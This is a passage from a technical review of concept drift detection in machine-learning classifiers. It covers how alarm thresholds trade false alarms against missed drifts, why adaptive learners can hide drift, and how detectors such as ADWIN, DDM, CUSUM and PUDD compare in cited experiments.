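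In this design, a false alarm does very little harm. If the system rebuilds the classifier from one batch, it replaces a model trained on 200 examples with another trained on 200. A false alarm can even help after a missed drift, because the frozen model stays wrong until the next alarm, true or false. In Vaquet and Hinder's experiment, by contrast, the learner would have kept adapting without an alarm, and a reset could discard hundreds of useful examples.

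A detector should therefore be compared with periodic or random resets at the same average rate. If the detector improves accuracy more, the timing of its alarms has some value. On INSECTS, DDM and ADWIN beat periodic resets by 7 to 13 percentage points with naive Bayes, which suggests that timing can help. But the periodic resets came every 60 examples, or about 880 times on the abrupt stream, so part of the difference may come from the number of resets rather than their timing.

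### Retraining on labels that add nothing

A needless restart can also waste labels. Oda tested several responses to an alarm, using 10 random seeds for each stream. The alarms came from Oda's monitor, which is designed to distinguish real drift from virtual drift. Each retraining used 2,000 labelled examples from the recent window.

| Response | SEA (real drift) | STAGGER (real drift) | Only the inputs change |
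|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 86.7% | 60.4% | 89.4% |
| Retrain after every alarm | 91.7% | 86.2% | 89.6% |
| Retrain once at a known real drift | 92.3% | 84.6% | 89.4% |
| Retrain only if the monitor reports real drift | 91.7% | 86.2% | 89.4% |

Retraining after real drift raised accuracy by 5 percentage points on SEA and almost 26 on STAGGER. When only the inputs changed, the system used 2,000 labels to retrain and gained just 0.2 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only 10 runs. The old model was still right about how labels depend on inputs, so training on new examples could improve it very little.

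On STAGGER, retraining after every alarm did better than retraining once at the exact moment of the change. Oda explains that the new rule required further retraining, which later alarms triggered. Repeated alarms after one drift helped here, unlike in most of Vaquet and Hinder's significant results. The benefit is plausible because a window of 2,000 examples can still contain many from before the drift at the first alarm, and fewer at later alarms.

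The needless retraining did not reduce accuracy, presumably because 2,000 examples were enough to relearn this simple problem. The labels used for retraining matter most when people must be paid to provide them, such as investigators who check suspicious payments. The spam filter gets its labels from its users anyway, so the main harm from a needless restart is the extra errors it makes while relearning.

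## Missed drifts and the choice of threshold

Raising a detector's threshold makes false alarms rarer, but it also delays detection and, if the threshold is high enough, causes the detector to miss drifts. Detectors miss some drifts at almost any threshold, either because the drifts do not raise the error rate or because the learner adapts before enough extra errors accumulate.

### Drift without a rise in errors

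Ross and colleagues assume that almost every drift makes the learner worse. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss*, show that a fixed model's error rate can rise even when no better model exists, and can stay the same even when one does.

Their first example has two kinds of input, which could be emails with and without a link. An email is junk exactly when it has a link, so a spam filter that goes by the link makes no errors. Then users start mislabeling a third of all emails at random. The filter's error rate rises to one third and a detector raises an alarm, but retraining cannot help because the filter's rule is still the best one available.

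The second example shows the opposite case, a drift that leaves the error stream unchanged. Suppose each message has a score, and four kinds of message are equally common: a wanted one at −1, a wanted one and a junk one both at 0, and a junk one at 1. The filter treats everything above −0.5 as junk. It is wrong only about the wanted message at 0, so its error rate is 25% (the paper mistakenly prints 1/2), and no other cutoff would do better. Spammers then change their wording, which moves the junk message at 0 to 0.5. The filter still gets 25% wrong, but a cutoff of 0.25 would now make no errors.

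The lowest achievable error rate rose from 0 to one third in the first example and fell from 25% to 0 in the second. Hinder and colleagues prove that if this minimum stays constant, a well-trained model's error rate rises exactly when retraining would help. The proof assumes a learning algorithm that finds the best model given enough data. An operator can't tell from the error stream whether the minimum has stayed constant, because the stream doesn't show how well other models would do.

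Virtual drift can also require a new model, depending on the learner. Suppose the label is positive whenever two features have the same sign, and the first feature is always negative at first and always positive later. A linear model trained on the early data gets every later example wrong, although the rule never changed. A decision tree can represent the whole rule, so it can learn the new part and keep the old one.

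On standard benchmarks, drift usually seems to raise a classifier's errors. Hinder and colleagues tested eight classifiers on 11 datasets and found that both real and virtual drift lowered accuracy in almost every case. The only unclear cases were two linear classifiers on one dataset with virtual drift. However, the researchers created the real drift by switching labels, which is especially likely to cause errors.

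### Monitoring uncertainty

A classifier's probabilities contain information that the zeros and ones leave out. If the spam filter gives a junk message a 95% probability of being junk, and later gives a similar one only 55%, both predictions are correct and the error stream records 0 each time. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, propose monitoring

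u = 1 − (the probability that the classifier gave to the true label).

For these two messages, u is 0.05 and 0.45. The measure still needs labels, because the detector has to know which label was true.

An example in the paper's extended version (2024) compares two windows of data, and a classifier gets half the examples wrong in each. In the first window, u is below 0.1 for the correct predictions and above 0.9 for the wrong ones. In the second, it is between 0.1 and 0.2 for the correct predictions and between 0.8 and 0.9 for the wrong ones. The classifier has become less certain, although its error rate hasn't changed.

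The drift detector PUDD tries many ways to split the recent data into an older and a newer part. For each split, it sorts the correct predictions into bins by uncertainty, puts all the wrong ones into another bin, and compares the two parts with a chi-square test. It raises an alarm if the smallest p-value is below a threshold. That threshold applies to each test separately, so the probability of a false alarm across all the splits is higher than the threshold.

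Lu and colleagues prove that if the proportions in all the bins stay the same, so does the error rate. They conclude that uncertainty is at least as sensitive a signal as the error rate. This is true when the distributions are known exactly, but with limited data, a test over many bins usually needs more examples than a test of the error rate alone to detect a simple rise in errors.

In a comparison with seven established detectors, using three classifiers on eight datasets, PUDD had the highest accuracy in 17 of the 24 combinations when the classifiers learned continuously. It was first in 15 when they trained only at the start and after alarms. These counts somewhat overstate PUDD's advantage, because it was tested with three threshold settings and each of the others with one. Some of the differences were also small. With naive Bayes on the Electricity dataset, PUDD reached 70.9% accuracy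 with continuous learning, compared with 70.1% for Page-Hinkley. Without continuous learning, PUDD did worse, reaching between 59% and 63%, compared with 70.0% for Page-Hinkley.

The comparison measured accuracy, so it doesn't establish that PUDD missed fewer drifts. Training variance may also cause more false alarms with PUDD's signal. In Heinrichs's experiments, monitoring a continuously trained network's confidence led to far more false alarms than monitoring its accuracy.

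### How a fast learner hides a drift

Even a drift that causes many errors can go undetected if the learner recovers quickly. Minato and colleagues call this the "blind spot paradox". Suppose a drift raises the spam filter's error rate by Δe, and updates bring it back to normal after W messages. During that time, a CUSUM test with an allowance of δ adds an average of Δe − δ per message to its sum, so the drift contributes about

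(Δe − δ)W.

With a jump of 0.30 that lasts 60 messages and δ = 0.01, the test statistic rises by an average of 0.29 × 60, or about 17. If the alarm threshold λ is 25, the test will probably miss the drift. At that average rate, the statistic would take about 86 messages to reach the threshold.

An unusually dense run of errors could still trigger an alarm. Minato and colleagues prove that the chance of a miss while the errors last is at least 1 − ε if

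λ ≥ s₀ + (Δe − δ)W + √( (W/2) · ln(W/ε) ),

where s₀ is the sum when the drift begins. If s₀ is zero, this guarantees a 95% chance of a miss only when the threshold is at least 32. The bound is cautious. If the filter's error rate rises from 0.10 to 0.40, the probability that the sum stays below 25 for all 60 messages is already about 97%. After the recovery, the sum falls by only 0.01 per message on average, so a late alarm is still possible.

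In the experiments, a CUSUM test monitored an adaptive random forest of ten trees through abrupt drifts of different sizes. With a threshold of 25, the test detected no drifts with a jump below 0.11. The detection rate rose to 92% near a jump of 0.33, then fell to 4% at 0.50, the largest jump tested. With a threshold of 50, the test detected fewer than 1% of drifts of any size.

The average peak of the CUSUM explains most of this pattern. It was about 5 for a jump of 0.03, about 33 for jumps between 0.19 and 0.25, and 19 for a jump of 0.50. A peak of 33 is equivalent to roughly 140 examples at the full jump of 0.25, and a peak of 19 to about 39 examples at a jump of 0.50. The forest therefore made fewer extra errors in total after the larger drift because it recovered much faster. The jumps in SEA are at most 0.21, which is too small to show the problem.

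In Minato and colleagues' replays with parts of the training switched off, the forest recovered mostly through updates inside the surviving trees, which absorbed 98.6% of the extra errors. The first replacement of a tree absorbed only 0.71%, but it greatly reduced detection. With a threshold of 50 and a jump of 0.33, the test detected 49 of 100 drifts when the forest could not replace any trees, 18 when it could make only the first replacement, and none with the normal forest.

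A share of 0.71% can matter this much because the total is so large. A forest that never adapted would make about 1,320 extra errors in 4,000 examples at this jump, and 0.71% of that is about nine errors. The sum has to reach 50 to raise an alarm, so nine errors can determine whether there is one.

The effect was even stronger on simulated financial data. With a single Hoeffding tree, Page-Hinkley detected 932 of 1,080 drifts and EDDM detected 882, but neither detected any with the adaptive forest. Minato and colleagues expect the same of DDM and ECDD but report no detection results for either. Their expectation is doubtful for ECDD, because its recent average depends mostly on the last ten or so results, so a burst of 60 examples should be long enough for it to detect.

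ADWIN compares two parts of a window instead of accumulating excess errors. It detected 1,063 of the 1,080 drifts with the adaptive forest, but its success depends on how often it tests for a change. River's ADWIN tests once every 32 examples by default. When the external ADWIN used this default and the detectors inside the forest tested after every example, the external ADWIN missed over half of the synthetic drifts with a jump above 0.35. When both tested after every example, it missed fewer than 5% of those with a jump above 0.30.

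### The price of a slower learner

Minato and colleagues also tried a non-adaptive random forest, which has no internal drift detectors and never replaces a tree. With this forest and a threshold of 25, Page-Hinkley detected every drift at jumps of 0.25 or more. On the financial data, it detected 913 of 1,080 drifts. However, the non-adaptive forest recovered slowly. After the largest synthetic drift, its accuracy was about 74.5%, compared with 98.5% for the adaptive forest.

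The result is surprisingly good given the replay experiment, in which blocking all replacements restored only 49% of detections. The lower threshold and the different detector may explain some of the difference. Minato and colleagues also suggest an untested design in which the forest delays its updates and replacements until the external detector raises an alarm.

Giving up 24 points of accuracy to make a drift detectable seems unjustified if the alarm's only purpose is to restart the learner, since the adaptive forest had already recovered without an alarm. It may be worthwhile if someone needs to know about the change, as with a new type of card fraud. Alternatively, a frozen copy could run alongside the adaptive forest, so that the copy's errors persist while the forest keeps adapting.

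### Between noise and evidence

Noise sets a lower limit on the threshold, because below it chance errors cause too many false alarms. If the learner adapts, the peak of the sum after a drift also sets an upper limit. Minato and colleagues describe a way to look for a threshold between the two:

1. Choose the range of error jumps that the detector needs to catch.
2. Simulate many drifts of each size and record the highest value the sum reaches.
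3. For each size, find the value that 95% of these peaks exceed, and take the lowest such value as the highest usable threshold.
4. Check that this threshold is high enough to meet the limit on false alarms.

For the ten-tree forest and jumps between 0.20 and 0.40, the highest usable threshold was 21.93. No threshold worked for jumps below 0.12, because any threshold low enough to detect the drift would also have caused too many false alarms. Extending the range to 0.50 made the calibration unreliable, because the forest often recovered too quickly. These values apply only to that forest on clean synthetic data, so the spam filter, with its error rate of 0.10, would need its own calibration.

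The same conflict arises without an adaptive forest. Oda's Page-Hinkley detector avoided false alarms but missed every SEA drift. The usable range of thresholds can also be very narrow. When Dasari (2026) calibrated ADWIN for a logistic model in *When to Retrain*, δ = 0.002 produced no false alarms, but δ = 0.001 sometimes missed an abrupt drift.

A threshold that works on one stream may also fail on another. *KAISEN* (2026) tested a drift monitor for clinical risk models in 48 runs, with thresholds of four, six and eight standard deviations. None of the three thresholds detected every drift. At six standard deviations, all 27 false alarms came from runs with one random seed, where the monitor detected all 16 drifts. With another seed, it raised no false alarms but missed 7 of 16 drifts. A threshold chosen as a compromise between the two seeds would have been too sensitive for some runs and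 not sensitive enough for others.

The same paper warns that a stricter threshold can make the average delay look short even though the detector has become worse at finding drift. The detector may miss the drifts that are hardest to detect, and these then drop out of the average.

### Rankings of ten detectors

Iovine and colleagues compared ten detectors on 16 synthetic and real-world streams with known drifts. They ran the simple grid classifier in nine configurations and kept all the detectors at their default settings. They counted the first alarm within a fixed window after a drift as a true detection, further alarms in the same window as repeats, and only alarms outside every window as false.

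They measured the share of drifts detected (TDR), the share of non-repeated alarms that were false (FAR), and the average delay as a fraction of the window (D). A single score combines the three:

M₁ = TDR × (1 − FAR) × (1 − D).

In the earlier example of 12,000 messages, the detector found one of two drifts after 340 messages (the limit was 1,000) and raised one false alarm. Its score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.165. If a higher threshold removed the false alarm but doubled the delay to 680 messages, the score would be 0.5 × 1 × 0.32 = 0.16. The two scores are almost equal, but an operator who has to investigate every alarm would probably prefer the higher threshold, and one who is losing money to fraud would probably prefer the lower one.

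ADWIN ranked first for the share of drifts detected and was among the fastest detectors, but it was also among those more prone to false alarms. Page-Hinkley and DDM raised few false alarms but detected drifts slowly. Most detectors did worse on gradual drifts than on abrupt ones. DDM's score varied more than most with the learner's configuration.

These rankings are for default settings, and a different threshold could give a detector more false alarms or more missed drifts. The rankings also depend on the window, because a drift detected just after the window closes counts as both a missed drift and a false alarm.

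DDM missed far more drifts in an older comparison than in Oda's experiment, where it missed 5%. Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, trained classifiers once and kept them fixed, so that adaptation could not mask a drift. On three balanced synthetic streams, each generated ten times, DDM and EDDM missed every abrupt drift, while ADWIN missed none and raised no false alarms.

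ADWIN did less well on real flight-delay data. With naive Bayes, it detected the weekend drift at once but raised a false alarm on one of the two days before the drift. With the other four classifiers, it raised false alarms on both days. Two days are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but these results show that a perfect result on synthetic streams may not carry over to real ones.

### Setting the threshold by cost

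An operator has to compare the harm from a needless restart with the harm from missing a drift. According to *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025), the best retraining schedule depends on the costs of retraining and of mistakes, and on the model's future performance. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) adds that the location of a drift matters. If the data change only where users rarely ask for predictions, keeping the old model does little harm.

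Suppose the spam filter has a long-run error rate of 0.10 that training variance moves up and down with a standard deviation of 0.01. The detector checks each window of 1,000 messages and restarts the filter if the error rate is above a limit. About once in 100,000 messages, a drift raises the long-run error rate to 0.13. Each needless restart causes 92 extra errors, as in the earlier example of a full reset, and each window before detection causes 30. The table treats the windows as independent and leaves out the cost of the justified restart, which is the same for every limit:

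| Alarm limit | False alarms per 100,000 messages | Average messages until detection | Total extra errors | Total harm if errors after a drift are ten times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 7.3 | 1,300 | 715 | 1,070 |
| 0.13 | 1.5 | 2,000 | 196 | 740 |
| 0.14 | 0.19 | 4,100 | 139 | 1,230 |
| 0.15 | 0.01 | 11,700 | 353 | 3,520 |

If all errors are equally harmful, 0.14 is the best of these limits, but 0.13 is better if the drift brings phishing messages and missing one is ten times as harmful as an ordinary error. The limit should also depend on how often drift occurs. If drift occurred only once in a million messages, there would be ten times as many false alarms per drift, so a higher limit would be best.

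Many operators can't put a number on these costs. *Change Detection in Probability Flow ODE* (2026) describes two ways to choose a threshold. A designer who can state the cost of delay relative to false alarms can calculate the exact optimum. One who can't can fix a tolerable average run length and accept the resulting delay. For the spam filter, tolerating one false alarm in about 500,000 messages would also give a limit of about 0.14. The second approach still involves a judgement about costs, because the run length determines how many drifts the detector finds late or misses.

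The harm from missing a drift depends heavily on how the learner adapts. Dasari compared never retraining with three alternatives: retraining on a schedule, when the error exceeded a fixed threshold, or after an ADWIN alarm. When a linear model updated after every example, none of the 54 comparisons between policies showed a difference large enough to matter in practice. When the model stayed frozen between retrainings, the choice of policy changed accuracy after the drift by 15 to 55 percentage points. Missing a drift therefore does much more harm with a frozen model, which favours a lower threshold.

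A limit on the number of retrainings is a reason to raise the threshold again. Dasari allowed only 5, 10 or 20 per stream, and the fixed error threshold used most of them on noise before the drift. ADWIN often missed gradual drifts and left many of its retrainings unused. Retraining on a schedule beat both detectors on abrupt and gradual drifts when the model was frozen, but the detectors did better when old concepts kept returning. On a fraud dataset that Dasari tried and then excluded, ADWIN used all its retrainings on false alarms in 51 of 54 test configurations.

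A system can also adjust its threshold as it runs. In *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compare three models for a while after each alarm. The first continues without a restart, the second adapts to the latest block of data, and the third adapts as if the alarm had come a block earlier. The system raises the threshold if the first model is the most accurate, keeps it the same if the second is, and lowers it if the third is.

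On a stream of flight records, this cut HDDM_W's alarms from 36 to 3 and raised the accuracy of naive Bayes from 48.6%, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing on this two-class task, to 58.3%. The method also improved accuracy in most of the other tests, but with HDDM_A on the same flight data, accuracy fell from 55.6% to 52.2% when the classifier trained only after alarms.

The researchers also prove that the best changing threshold is at least as good as the best fixed one. This is true almost by definition, because a changing threshold can stay constant, and it doesn't guarantee that their algorithm will find a good one. Their method is particularly weak at handling missed drifts because it makes comparisons only after an alarm. If the threshold rises too high for any drift to reach, the system cannot lower it again.

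Accuracy is also the wrong target when people need to know about a drift that the learner has already adapted to. An operator could then use one threshold for restarting the learner and another for notifying an investigator. With an adaptive forest like the one Minato and colleagues calibrated, the restart threshold could be high, because the forest recovers on its own. The notification threshold would have to be below about 22 to catch most drifts with jumps between 0.20 and 0.40, and how far below would depend on how much time the investigator has.
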